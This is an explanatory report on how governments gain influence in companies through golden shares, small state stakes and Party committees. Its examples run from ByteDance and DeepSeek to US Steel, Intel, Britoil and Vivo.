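The effect of party-building on a company's value is harder to determine. In *Foreign Political Interference in the Governance of Listed Companies*, Chen and Lin (2021) studied how Chinese firms listed in Hong Kong reacted to the policy, and they argue that the market's response depends on how regulators, investors and other stakeholders interact. A simple comparison of share prices is therefore hard to interpret, especially since the firms that accepted the most intrusive provisions already differed from the others in their owners and listings.

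### The 1% stakes in internet companies

The Chinese state has long owned newspapers and broadcasters, but private companies built the big internet platforms. In 2013 Xi encouraged the use of special management shares in media companies, according to the data company Sayari (2026). A government fund would take a small stake in a large media company or its subsidiary. The company could then grow with private and foreign money while the state kept some influence.

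The best-known example is at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In April 2021 a state investor called WangTouZhongWen took 1% of a subsidiary, Beijing ByteDance Technology, and ByteDance kept the other 99%. The South China Morning Post reported that a fund under the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, owned 40% of the investor through a subsidiary. Companies under the Beijing city government and the state broadcaster split the other 60% equally.

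The state paid 2 million yuan, or about $309,000, for its stake in a ByteDance unit, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*. That was exactly 1% of the unit's registered capital, so the state paid only face value. ByteDance was then the world's most valuable privately held technology company, according to The Information.

The purchase brought a seat on the unit's three-member board, which went to Wu Shugang, according to BusinessLIVE's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board* (2021). The China Project's *TikTok is mostly owned by Americans* cites a Financial Times report that Wu has a say over strategy, investment, mergers and the allocation of profits, and a vote on the group's top three executives and their pay, but it also mentions reports that he rarely attends. The other two directors can outvote Wu unless the unit's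 articles require unanimity, so he may not have a veto.

The stake is only in the Beijing unit, which holds some of the licences for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and for the news app Toutiao, according to Yang and Goh (2021). A chart published by ByteDance and described by Fortune (2023) shows TikTok Ltd. in another part of the group, under the parent company in the Cayman Islands. Euronews (2021) reported that the deal gave the government no stake in TikTok. A person familiar with the deal told BusinessLIVE that ByteDance had negotiated for the state to invest in the Beijing unit instead of the holding company. ByteDance later renamed the unit after Douyin to reduce the confusion, according to The Information. The separation is real in company law, but it doesn't stop the authorities from pressuring ByteDance's executives and staff in Beijing.

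The social media company Weibo had made a similar deal a year earlier. In April 2020 another state investor, WangTouTongDa, bought into Weibo's Chinese unit, Weimeng, and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors, according to NDTV's account of a Weibo securities filing. The investor holds 1% of Weimeng, which owns licences that Weibo needs to operate. Weibo has told investors that the stake carries a veto over some content decisions and some of Weimeng's future financings. On the published terms, this veto makes the stake more like a golden share than the one in ByteDance's unit.

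Investors and corporate lawyers in China told Oster and Osawa in 2021 that the state would probably take similar stakes in Tencent, Alibaba and the video company Kuaishou next, as part of an effort to oversee all social media and news. State-backed investors have since taken such stakes in units of Kuaishou and Alibaba, and in January 2023 the press reported that Tencent was discussing one. The Alibaba stake is in a subsidiary, Guangzhou Lujiao, rather than the listed parent. The rights attached to these later stakes are less clear than those at Weibo.

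### How this differs from a British special share

A British special share matters only when the company proposes a reserved matter, but a Party committee is there every day.

| Instrument | Where its powers come from | When it can act | Can it make the company do something? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party committee in a state-owned firm | Company law, Party rules and usually the articles | Before any major decision, and when senior jobs fall vacant | Yes, through managers who owe their jobs to the Party |
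| Party committee in a private firm | Company law and Party rules, rarely the articles | At any time, mainly on staff and Party matters | Only by persuasion |
| Special management share | The terms of an investment in one Chinese unit | At that unit's board meetings, or when a matter subject to a veto arises | Not by itself |
| British special share | The company's articles | When the company proposes a reserved matter | No |

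Because the Party is continuously present inside the company, it gets information that the minister who holds BAE's special share lacks. For example, a Party secretary who chairs the board hears the board's discussions.

The British golden share is predictable because the company's articles list the reserved matters. Nobody can list a Party committee's powers this way, because much of its authority comes from what its members could do to a manager's career or a company's reputation. Investors would find this informal authority even harder to predict than the French minister's powers over Elf, and they have no formal decision to challenge in court.

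### Are the committees mostly ceremonial?

Party committees in private firms may well be mostly ceremonial. The private firms that amended their articles of association usually chose the symbolic provisions, and hardly any agreed to make one person both chairman and Party secretary. Committee members are usually employees, who depend on the company for their pay. They may be more useful to the owner as a link to local officials than to the Party as supervisors. If Wu, the government-appointed director at a ByteDance unit, rarely attends meetings, even a board seat may involve little day-to-day supervision.

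Others think the Party has more power than its formal rights suggest. Lin and Milhaupt argue that any Chinese firm needs the Party's favor to grow, whoever owns it. Lin and Puchniak point out in *Institutional Investors in China* that the Party also controls many institutional investors, directly or indirectly, a fact legal scholars had largely overlooked. Shareholders who look independent of the state may therefore follow its policy. Regulators can also act without any rights inside a company. In November 2020 they halted the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin.

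The second view is more convincing about the Party's power as a whole, but it gives little reason to think the committees themselves are powerful. If a regulator can stop a listing with two days' notice, the owner will listen to the Party whether or not the company has a committee. In private firms, committees and 1% stakes probably matter mainly as sources of information and as early warnings of what officials want. The veto over content at Weibo is an exception, since it lets the state block content in advance. In state-owned firms the committee has more power of its own, because its leaders also run the company.

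### State money in AI developers

State-backed investment has become so important in Chinese technology that *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) reported a debate about how to balance risk and innovation. The clearest example at an AGI developer is DeepSeek, which took outside money for the first time in June 2026. It raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation of about 400 billion yuan. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, contributed about 20 billion yuan, which would let him keep control of the company's direction, according to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). Liang told investors that DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent.

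The National AI Industry Investment Fund, a state investor, got better terms than DeepSeek's other outside investors. It invested 1 billion yuan directly in the company, with voting rights and no lock-up. The others had to put their money into a partnership that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, manages and leave it there for five years, according to TrendForce (2026). Tencent and the retailer JD got no votes, according to Techmeme's summary of a Bloomberg report.

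At that valuation, 1 billion yuan buys about 0.25% of the company, which is too small a stake to block anything with ordinary votes. The direct holding may be more useful for the information it gives the fund. Under Article 57 of the *Company Law of the People's Republic of China*, a shareholder in a limited liability company may read the board's resolutions and ask to inspect the company's accounts. The article doesn't give investors in Liang's partnership these rights at DeepSeek, because they are partners in the partnership and not shareholders in DeepSeek. The fund's stake is in DeepSeek's main operating company, whereas the state's 1% at ByteDance is in a subsidiary with limited functions.

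The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions invested in DeepSeek's second funding round in October 2026. State investors supplied about 27% of the 105.5 billion yuan raised, up from 2% of the first round, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which relayed The Information's figures. They included China Mobile, China Telecom and the insurer China Life.

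Company records from November show that the second-round investors' partnership holds 17.3% of DeepSeek, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. If state investors supplied 27% of the partnership's money, they indirectly own a little under 5% of DeepSeek. China Mobile, one of the largest contributors, would indirectly own about 1.3%. If the second partnership works like the first, none of these investors can vote directly on DeepSeek's affairs.

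Liang has given up very little control by the measures company lawyers use. But the Party has a say in choosing the people who run China Mobile and China Telecom, and DeepSeek needs the internet regulator's approval to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. Officials who wanted to delay a new model could use that approval process without asking the shareholders.

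## What powers has the US government taken in companies since 2025?

Since 2025 the US government has arranged to take shares, rights to buy shares or vetoes in about 40 companies. Its widest powers are at US Steel, where a single share lets President Donald Trump block plant closures and appoint a director. The government owns about a tenth of the chip maker Intel's shares but has promised to vote with the board on most matters. Its influence at the rare earths producer MP Materials comes mainly from long contracts that keep the company profitable.

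### The golden share in US Steel

Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, announced in December 2023 that it planned to buy US Steel. President Joe Biden blocked the purchase in January 2025 on national security grounds. Trump ordered a new review that April and cleared the deal in June, on condition that the companies signed a national security agreement and gave the government a golden share. Cooley, Carone and Liu (2025) say in *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* that no president had previously reopened a review that a predecessor had closed. As far as they know, CFIUS had also never required a perpetual golden share.

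Nippon Steel now owns all of US Steel's ordinary shares. The golden share is one share of Class G preferred stock, and its rights are in US Steel's certificate of incorporation. According to Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* and the company's own summary, US Steel needs consent to:

- reduce the investment that Nippon Steel promised, which is nearly $11 billion by 2028
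- change its name, move its headquarters or move its legal home abroad
- transfer production or jobs out of the United States
- close or idle its American plants
- make a material purchase of a competing American business
- take certain decisions on trade, labour and foreign sourcing

The share has no end date, but its protections for the plants expire. According to S&P Global (2025), the company may not close, idle or sell Granite City Works in Illinois before 18 June 2027, or any other plant before 18 June 2035. There are exceptions for temporary idling and acts of God.

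The deal also requires US Steel to keep its average spot price over any six months at or above 85% of the average of a market index. If the index averaged $865 a ton, roughly the market price in June 2025, the floor would be about $735. An analyst at S&P Global thought the floor would make little difference, because the company sells much of its steel at fixed prices or at prices already tied to an index.

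### Whose consent does US Steel need?

US Steel's charter names Donald Trump personally, whereas a British special share belongs to whoever holds a particular ministerial office. While Trump is president, the company needs "the written consent of Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee". At any other time, it needs the consent of the Treasury and Commerce departments.

The White House told the Associated Press that the share was "not granted to Trump specifically, but to whoever the president is", but the charter gives later presidents no right of consent of their own.

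The difference may not matter much in practice. Stephen Heifetz, a former CFIUS official, told S&P Global that the departments ultimately report to the president, so a later president could probably tell them what to decide. Trump's powers also end when he leaves office. But the clause lets him decide alone, without two departments that might object.

The charter also bars anyone affiliated with the investment firm Ancora from acting as Trump's designee. In February 2025, Ancora, a US Steel shareholder, had called for the company's chief executive to be replaced. Terms that were supposed to protect national security therefore gave the company's managers some protection from Ancora.

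### The Granite City reversal

In early September 2025, less than three months after the deal closed, US Steel told the 800 workers at its Granite City plant that operations would stop in November, though it planned to keep paying them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, learned of the plan and called the chief executive, David Burritt. *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Lutnick said he would not allow the halt and that Trump would use the golden share.

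US Steel reversed its decision within days. It said it had wanted to maintain flexibility and was pleased to have found a way to keep processing steel slabs at the plant.

The threat alone made US Steel back down. Paoli describes a phone call but no formal request for consent or written refusal. US Steel therefore never tested whether it needed consent, though it might have argued that the halt was temporary. It had little reason to dispute the point with a government that had just approved its sale.

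British ministers have no such power at BAE. The US intervention may only have delayed a halt at Granite City, though, because the plant's protection expires in June 2027.

### A federal official on the board

In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, dated 20 November 2025, Trump (2025) told the company that he held the golden share. He made William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, his designee, so Kimmitt can give or refuse consent on his behalf. He also appointed David Shapiro, chief counsel of the Commerce Department's Investment Accelerator, to US Steel's board. Each man keeps his role while he works for the federal government, unless Trump decides otherwise.

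The companies had announced that the government would appoint an "independent director". Shapiro is a serving government lawyer, though he may be independent of Nippon Steel. His seat gives the government access to board discussions. Britain gave up that access at BAE in 2002.

Trump's letter also said the share lets the president "oversee U.S. Steel's activities", which suggests much broader power than a list of vetoes and one board seat.

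### Intel: a large stake with few powers

In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 433.3 million Intel shares at $20.47 each, or about $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the company. Klaassen (2026) points out in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* that much of the money came from unpaid grants the government had already promised Intel under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support American chip making. Intel therefore had to give up shares for money it had expected to receive as a subsidy.

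In the Intel deal, the government also gave up the clawback and profit-sharing terms of an earlier $2.2 billion grant, according to *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026). Intel delivered about two-thirds of the shares when the deal closed. The rest are in escrow until the company meets milestones under a Pentagon chip programme.

The US government has no board seat or special right to information at Intel, and it has agreed to vote with the board on most matters. In most disputes, almost a tenth of the votes will therefore go against an investor who challenges the board. The French state used its shares to defeat Renault's board, but the US government has largely promised not to do that at Intel.

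The US government has a warrant that discourages Intel from selling control of its foundry business, which makes chips, but does not prevent a sale. *Trump’s Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies* (Ehsan, 2026) describes the terms. For five years, the government can buy a further 5% of Intel for $20 a share if Intel's holding in the business falls below 51%. Intel's shares closed at $93.74 on 27 October 2026. At that price, the right would be worth more than $15 billion, largely at the expense of the other shareholders.

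### MP Materials: the government as customer and guarantor

In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials. The stock pays a 7% dividend and converts into ordinary shares at $30.03 each. The Pentagon also received a warrant for 11.2 million more shares at the same price. Together, the preferred stock and the warrant could give the Pentagon about 15% of the company and make it the largest shareholder.

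The contracts that came with the Pentagon's stock in MP Materials probably matter more than the stock itself. For ten years, the Pentagon guarantees MP a price of $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium oxide, a rare earth material used in strong magnets. The Deep Dive's *Pentagon Takes 15% Stake In Rare Earth Producer MP Materials* put the market price at about $55. If it stayed there, the guarantee would cost taxpayers about $55 million for every thousand tonnes. *Billionaire turns Pentagon into Trump’s defense investment wing* reports that the Pentagon also promised a military or commercial buyer for every magnet from MP's planned factory.

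MP's other shareholders could outvote the Pentagon's 15% stake, but the company would find it hard to oppose a customer that guarantees it twice the market price. The Pentagon also depends on MP, because it wants the magnets and has made a ten-year commitment.

Other deals give the government more formal rights. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) told clients that federal agencies increasingly use preferred stock to gain powerful governance rights, which can include vetoes over mergers, sales, stock market listings or charter changes. In September 2026 the Pentagon agreed to invest $450 million in the tungsten producer Elmet for 19.9% of the company and the right to appoint an independent director, according to InternetUA's *Пентагон інвестує $450 млн у виробника вольфраму Elmet* (2026). Smitson (2026), in *Trump Administration's Equity Portfolio Reaches 34 Deals*, compared the Pentagon's tungsten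 stake to a golden share.

| Company | What the government provided | What it received | Main source of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Steel | Clearance for a foreign takeover | One golden share | Vetoes and one director |
| Intel | About $8.9 billion, much of it promised grants | 9.9% and a conditional warrant | The cost of selling control of the foundries |
| MP Materials | $400 million, a price floor and guaranteed buyers | Preferred stock and a warrant, together worth about 15% if converted | Ten-year contracts |
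| Elmet | $450 million | Preferred stock for a 19.9% stake | One director |

### How many companies, and how much money?

No federal agency publishes a complete list, so the usual figures come from think tanks. The libertarian Cato Institute had counted 40 companies by late October 2026, and Klaassen gave the same number on 19 November. Cato's *Government Ownership Dashboard* counts each company once and includes pending deals, unused warrants and the golden share in US Steel. It excludes deals by the Development Finance Corporation (DFC), a federal development bank, because Congress expressly allowed it to buy minority stakes. The Council on Foreign Relations includes the DFC's deals and counts 43.

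The government therefore owns part of fewer than 40 companies so far. On 22 October 2026, for example, the Commerce Department signed letters of intent to give four companies $389 million in research awards in return for non-voting stakes. Two of them, Helion and Commonwealth Fusion Systems, are trying to generate power from nuclear fusion. The letters are not final agreements, so these deals could still change or collapse.

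The government has invested about $30 billion, according to a Council on Foreign Relations estimate in 金融界's *特朗普政府持股版图横跨40多家公司，投入约300亿美元！* (2026). The council's tracker, Hillman's *Washington’s Growing Portfolio* (2026), listed $27.7 billion across 39 deals at the end of July. The holdings are worth more than the government invested because Intel's share price has risen so much. The Intel stake alone was worth as much as $61 billion at one point and about $41 billion in late October. There is no reliable total for the value of the holdings because some of the other companies have no publicly traded shares.

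### The start-up that refused

The government has not taken a majority stake in any company, but Lutnick has asked for one. In July 2026 he asked the battery start-up Pure Lithium for 51%, according to a Reuters report summarised in Evertiq's *Lutnick asked battery startup Pure Lithium to accept US takeover* (2026). In return the government would have paid for a factory that Pure Lithium would not own or control. The company refused because it thought the stake could attract public scrutiny and make it harder to raise money later.

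Pure Lithium could refuse fairly easily. DeHaven (2026) notes in *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick’s Federal Takeover Attempt* that refusing is harder for a company that needs a federal permit or is waiting for promised money. Nippon Steel needed clearance, and Intel was waiting for grants.

Lithium Americas, which is developing a large lithium mine, needed a federal loan. In September 2025 the White House asked for equity as part of changes to the loan's terms, and the company agreed, according to Axios' *White House seeks equity stake to close lithium finance deal* (2025).

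### The administration's case

The administration argues that taxpayers who take a risk on a company should share in its success. Discussing Lithium Americas, a White House official told Reuters that "there's no such thing as free money", according to *Trump wants piece of company in charge of America’s biggest lithium mine*. After the Intel deal, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared the government's stakes to a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund.

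Intel is the best evidence for this argument. In October 2026, the government's shares were worth more than four times what it had paid for them, whereas an ordinary grant would have left nearly all of that gain with other shareholders. But one very successful investment is weak evidence about the other deals. The government also hasn't sold the shares, and their value had already fallen about $20 billion from its peak.

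The second argument is that the United States needs secure supplies. China controls more than 90% of the world's magnet output, according to The Deep Dive. After China tightened its limits on tungsten exports in early 2025, the price of tungsten rose more than eightfold. Congress has supported the general aim with $5 billion for the Pentagon's Industrial Base Fund and $2 billion for the national stockpile. A speaker at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing said the money had already produced benefits and mentioned the deal with MP Materials.

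This is a good argument for supporting mines and factories, but a weaker one for owning shares in them. The Pentagon could have offered MP a guaranteed price and guaranteed buyers without taking equity. The shares mainly let taxpayers recover some of the profit those guarantees create.

### Is it legal?

According to Roytburg, only the DFC, of the four agencies that have made these investments, has clear legal authority to own shares. Congress gave it that power in 2018, mainly for development projects abroad. The Commerce Department paid for its Intel shares with money meant for grants, and the Energy Department's request to Lithium Americas was tied to a loan. Mueller (2026) reported in *‘This pushes the boundaries’* that the White House had helped the Pentagon explain why its stock deals were legal. A legal opinion explained the reasoning for stakes in more than half a dozen companies.

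The disagreement is largely about whether permission to give a company money includes permission to ask for shares in return. The administration can argue that taxpayers get a better deal if the government receives shares in return for grants. Critics can answer that Congress explicitly authorised share ownership for the DFC and could have done the same for the other agencies. The courts may never settle the matter, because the companies agreed to the deals and American taxpayers can rarely sue over federal spending.

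The golden share in US Steel seems legally more secure. The Deep Dive's *Trump Admin OKs US Steel Buyout With “Golden Share”* reported that some scholars saw similarities to *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a presidential seizure of steel mills. But no statute authorized that seizure, while Trump used a law that lets presidents block foreign takeovers, and Nippon Steel accepted his terms. The article also suggested that shareholders might sue the directors for issuing the share, but this now looks unlikely because the only other shareholder is Nippon Steel.

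Lawyers disagree about how new the arrangement is. David Plotinsky, who once led the Justice Department's foreign investment reviews, told S&P Global that it was not very different from what CFIUS often demands. Cooley and colleagues worry that CFIUS could now require golden shares in many other deals and "effectively nationalize" American businesses. "Nationalize" is too strong a word for a share that brings the government no profits and does not let it run the company. But the vetoes at US Steel cover much more than foreign control, and they give Washington a say in how a company from an allied country runs its plants.

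### Missing records and political favour

The government's last large portfolio of company shares came from the bank rescue of 2008. Congress created an oversight panel for that programme and a special inspector general who reported every quarter, but the current stakes have neither. Federal budget rules treat a share purchase as spending and provide little means of showing returns, so no budget document shows the gain on the government's Intel shares. The companies that are not publicly traded file nothing with the securities regulator, and US Steel's full national security agreement is secret.

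Public Citizen's *Mining Billions in the Dark* (2026) criticises the risks that taxpayers bear in mining deals. One of its examples is an $85 million investment in Strategic Bauxite USA, which the White House initially named as Standard Bauxite, an unrelated Turkish company. Members of Congress have to seek details themselves. In March 2026 Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Lutnick about the government's stake in USA Rare Earth (Lofgren (2026)).

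Secrecy matters more because a few officials choose which companies benefit. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg has personally decided which companies get Defense Production Act money, according to *Billionaire turns Pentagon into Trump’s defense investment wing*. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that markets need general rules instead of "personalized bargains", and that better disclosure would not be enough.

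The president's own investments add to the concern. Roytburg reported that accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, months after the government's purchase had pushed up the price. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says his assets are in a trust managed by his children. Trump's son Eric denied that any family member chooses individual stocks, according to Fortune (2026). Even so, the president benefits personally if his government's decisions raise Intel's share price.

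These facts show conflicts of interest and wide discretion, but they don't prove that the government chose any company as a political favour. Proving or disproving that would require the missing records, such as the terms of each deal and the reasons for rejecting other companies.

The powers may well outlast the Trump administration. Schatz (2026), in *The Trump administration is taking stakes in more companies*, reported that some Democrats want to explore using equity stakes for their own climate and labour policies, with more safeguards and transparency. A company that accepted the government as a passive shareholder in 2025 could face more demands from it after the 2028 election, unless their contract limits what the government can do with its shares.

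## How often have governments used their vetoes, and what do the vetoes cost?

Governments have rarely used a golden share to formally block a deal. British ministers more often traded their vetoes for promises, gave them up early, or only threatened to use them. Nobody has a reliable figure for the cost, partly because a veto may discourage bids that the public never hears about.

In February 2000 the MP Vincent Cable asked the Treasury which companies still had golden shares and how often ministers had used them to intervene in the past year. The reply, in Hansard (2000), listed 25 companies and three interventions, none of them a refusal. The gas company BG, Cable and Wireless, and ScottishPower had each asked for consent to restructure, and ministers had given it. The Treasury minister, Stephen Timms, could not be certain that there had been no other cases, which suggests that nobody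 kept a central record.

Jack observed in *How Level a Playing Field Does Company Law Provide* that the British government had waived its golden shares in takeovers more often than it had exercised them.

### Britoil: promises in return for a veto

The government's special share in Britoil, a North Sea oil producer, was unusually powerful. It took effect once someone made a formal offer for more than half of the ordinary shares, or gained control of that many. The government could then call a shareholders' meeting and outvote everyone else on any resolution, as the chancellor, Nigel Lawson, explained in Hansard (1988). So a bidder could own most of Britoil without being able to choose its board.

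On 18 December 1987, with BP interested in buying Britoil, the Treasury announced that in present circumstances it would use the special share to stop any bidder from gaining control of the board. By 1 February 1988, BP had nevertheless arranged to buy a 24% stake from the American oil company Arco, which would bring its holding to nearly 54% (Hansard (1988)). Lawson now stressed that the share existed to prevent "unacceptable" changes of control. Whether BP was acceptable would depend on negotiations. Three days later the trade secretary decided not to refer the bid to the Monopolies and Mergers Commission (Hansard (1988)), so the share became the government's main source of leverage.

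Lawson announced the result on 23 February, by which time BP owned about 80% of Britoil. According to Hansard (1988), BP undertook to:

- spend £300 million to £325 million a year on North Sea exploration by 1990, compared with about £200 million for the two companies in 1988
- try to increase the recoverable reserves in Britoil's fields by at least 5%
- run its British, Norwegian and Irish oil production from Glasgow
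- make sure that the takeover did not reduce total employment in Aberdeen and Glasgow
- agree Britoil's chairman and most of its non-executive directors with the government

In return, the government would not use the special share as long as BP kept its promises. Lawson said ministers could dismiss Britoil's entire board if BP broke them.

Labour's John Smith called the deal "window dressing". He reminded Lawson of his 1982 description of the golden share as a "formidable deterrent", and it had plainly not deterred BP. Conservative MPs replied that the share was meant to keep Britoil in British hands. It may have helped to do that, although Arco could have preferred BP's money to a long fight.

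In July 1990 the energy minister Peter Morrison told Parliament that BP had kept all its promises and that the government would redeem its golden share in Britoil. He said that estimated reserves in Britoil's producing fields had risen by 24.5%, that BP expected to spend £310 million on exploration that year, and that it had added a net total of about 500 jobs in Scotland (Hansard, 1990). The rise in reserves was almost five times the 5% target, so that promise probably cost BP little.

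Other promises were harder to judge. BP had announced 970 redundancies in Aberdeen and Glasgow, and unions said Scottish staff were losing their jobs to make room for people from London. According to McGregor, the House of Commons Energy Committee concluded that BP had kept the letter of its promise on jobs but was not convinced it had fully kept the spirit. The opposition also complained that BP's drilling figures included wells on acreage it had since sold. Of the 87 wells planned for 1990, BP itself would operate only 39.

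The committee had wanted the government to keep the share for the time being. Morrison replied that BP's letter covered the period up to 1990 and that the company should then be as free as any other. The government had therefore exchanged a veto with no end date for promises that it enforced for less than three years. Even so, it got more than it would have by just approving the takeover, and BP had few other reasons to make so many written promises.

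### Jaguar: a veto waived early

On 31 October 1989 the trade secretary, Nicholas Ridley, told Parliament that he would let Jaguar's shareholders abolish the 15% limit on individual holdings by a 75% majority vote. The limit and the special share behind it were due to expire in 14 months. General Motors and Ford were already building stakes, as the Los Angeles Times' *Britain to Drop Rule That Bars Sale of Jaguar* reported. *Britain Eases Curb On Jaguar* (Prokesch, 1989) reported that the announcement surprised Jaguar. Its chairman, Sir John Egan, heard about it at 11.45 that morning (Hansard's *Jaguar plc*), less than four hours before Ridley spoke.

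Ridley argued that Jaguar needed a stronger partner and that speculation about his veto was distorting everybody's decisions. Labour's Bryan Gould asked why Ridley had not used the share to get assurances from the bidders, as Lawson had done with BP. Ridley answered that the board should judge what was best for the company, and that he would have no power over a bidder once the share expired (Hansard, 1989). He added that the share had never given ministers a say over factories, research or new models.

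His point about the expiry date is weaker than it sounds. Two rich companies wanted Jaguar, and neither could be sure of winning if it had to wait until 1991. The New York Times' *Ford to Buy Jaguar for $2.38 Billion* (1989) reports that within days Ford offered that sum, nearly twice Jaguar's earlier market value, and that General Motors said publicly that such a price "could not be justified". A bidder prepared to pay that much might also have signed a contract about British factories, and that contract could have outlasted the share.

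Jaguar's shareholders gained a lot from the waiver, but the government got no promises for itself. One Conservative MP said both bidders had already committed to keeping research and corporate control in Coventry. Ridley did not make his consent conditional on those commitments.

### National Power and PowerGen: a refusal before any bid

National Power generated about a quarter of Britain's electricity in 1996. The Independent reported that the American utility Southern Company had spent almost a year preparing to bid for it. The government seemed ready for another bargain like the one over Britoil. The newspaper said ministers planned to allow the merger in return for a big shake-up of the industry.

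The trade secretary, Ian Lang, announced that he would keep the permanent golden shares in National Power and PowerGen, which limited any investor to a 15% stake in either company. Southern had not made a formal offer, so Lang had nothing to veto, but the announcement appeared to end its plan to bid more than £8 billion. National Power's shares fell 32p (almost 6%) to 527p and PowerGen's fell 12p (about 2%) to 536p, according to The Independent's *Lang's hold on golden shares stuns generators*.

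Just after stopping the two generators from buying regional electricity companies, Lang said they should stay independent until the electricity market was fully competitive. He argued in The Irish Times' *Lang defends decisions on power* that a new market might need protection so that change was not "snuffed out" too early.

Stephen Littlechild, the electricity regulator, had also said that he would oppose Southern's bid, because the company already owned South Western Electricity. His objection applied to Southern in particular, whereas Lang's announcement seemed to rule out every buyer, including those with no other British power business. If competition was the concern, the golden share seemed to exclude more buyers than necessary.

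The shares still put bidders off two years later, when The Herald's *Power company generates more takeover talk* called any offer for National Power a potential "political hot potato". By January 2001 the government had redeemed both shares at the companies' request. A minister explained in Hansard (2001) that the trade secretary had first decided each share was no longer needed and then asked the company for benefits for consumers. This order was odd, because a company that knows the minister has already decided to give up a veto has little reason to offer anything in return.

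### Vivo: a veto that lasted four weeks

Portugal used its veto openly. Portugal Telecom and the Spanish company Telefónica each owned half of Brasilcel, which owned about 60% of Vivo, Brazil's largest mobile operator. In May 2010 Telefónica offered €5.7 billion for Portugal Telecom's half. Telefónica raised its offer to €6.5 billion in early June, according to *EU rules against Portugal's use of golden share in Brazil deal*, and to €7.15 billion on 29 June, the day before Portugal Telecom's shareholders voted.

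The Portuguese government first asked state-owned banks that held shares to oppose the sale, according to *An Iberian falling out*. But 73.9% of the votes were in favour, on a turnout of just under 70% (Telecompaper, *Portugal govt blocks Vivo sale to Telefonica*), so the holders of about half of all the shares had backed the sale. The government then used its golden shares to block it. The prime minister, José Sócrates, said he was acting "in the national interest" (Hatton, 2010, *Portugal blocks Telefonica bid for Vivo*).

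| Date in 2010 | Event | Days after the veto |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June | Shareholders approve €7.15 billion; the government vetoes the sale | 0 |
| 8 July | The European Court of Justice rules against the golden shares | 8 |
| 17 July | Telefónica withdraws its offer | 17 |
| 28 July | The companies agree a sale at €7.5 billion | 28 |
| 27 September | Telefónica pays the first €4.5 billion | 89 |

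When Telefónica withdrew, it refused Portugal Telecom's request for more time, according to Reuters' *Telefonica gives up on PT's Vivo stake* (2010). It also threatened to dissolve the joint venture. The final price was €350 million, or about 5%, above the offer the government had vetoed (Mobile World Live's *Telefonica to buy Vivo from Portugal Telecom*). Shareholders had already accepted the lower figure, so the veto probably brought in some extra money. The gain may have been smaller than it looks, because Telefónica's *Agreement with Portugal Telecom* (2010) let it pay €3 billion of the price in later instalments, the last due in October 2011.

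Portugal Telecom spent half the proceeds on 22% of Oi, another Brazilian operator, according to Capacity Media's *Telefonica wins control of Brazil's Vivo*. Oi dominated fixed-line telephony but was fourth in mobile. Fierce Network's *Telefonica wins Vivo for EU7.5b* cites a report in the Spanish newspaper El País that the Portuguese government had cleared the final deal. Sócrates could therefore say that Portugal Telecom had stayed in Brazil, but the company had exchanged joint control of the market leader for a minority stake in a weaker mobile operator.

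The Court's ruling undermined the veto and may have hastened the sale, but the government might have settled anyway once it had a better price and an alternative investment in Brazil.

### One formal veto in four cases

| Outcome | Case | Power held | What the government did | What it gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Vivo, 2010 | Veto over strategic decisions at Portugal Telecom | Overruled a shareholder vote, then accepted a sale 28 days later | €350 million more for the company and time to find another Brazilian investment |
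| Bargained | Britoil, 1987–88 | Power to outvote all other shareholders after a takeover | Agreed not to use it | Promises on exploration, jobs and a Glasgow headquarters |
| Waived | Jaguar, 1989 | Veto over lifting a 15% limit | Gave consent 14 months early | An end to the uncertainty, but no promises |
| Threat sufficed | National Power and PowerGen, 1996 | Veto over lifting a 15% limit | Said that it would keep the shares | Two generators that stayed independent |

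A count of formal vetoes would include only Vivo, where the government allowed the sale four weeks later. Lang's 1996 announcement blocked no actual offer but affected the company for much longer. Granite City was a smaller example of influence without a formal veto, as a telephone call made US Steel back down.

These cases are not a fair sample, because all of them involved large companies, determined buyers and public arguments. The 1999 restructurings attracted far less attention, and routine consents like these may well be the most common use of a golden share.

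### The bids that nobody made

A company that expects a minister to refuse its bid will often not make one. Other potential bidders may not know whether to expect a refusal. When an MP asked in 1995 in what circumstances the government would use its golden shares, the Treasury answered that it was "not possible to define in advance" (Hansard (1995)). This vagueness lets a government decide each case as it arises, but it can also deter buyers whom ministers would have approved.

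The best evidence that golden shares deter takeovers even when governments don't use their vetoes comes from Britain's twelve regional electricity companies. Golden shares had kept every shareholder's stake in them below 15% since privatisation in 1990, and all twelve shares expired on 31 March 1995. Oxera found that within two years, buyers had made successful offers for eleven of the companies. Seven of the buyers were American, including Southern, which bought South Western Electricity less than six months after the shares expired.

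The first bidder came forward before the golden shares expired. In December 1994 the conglomerate Trafalgar House announced that it was considering an offer for Northern Electric. The government said the next day that it would keep its golden shares until the end of March, and Northern's share price dipped.

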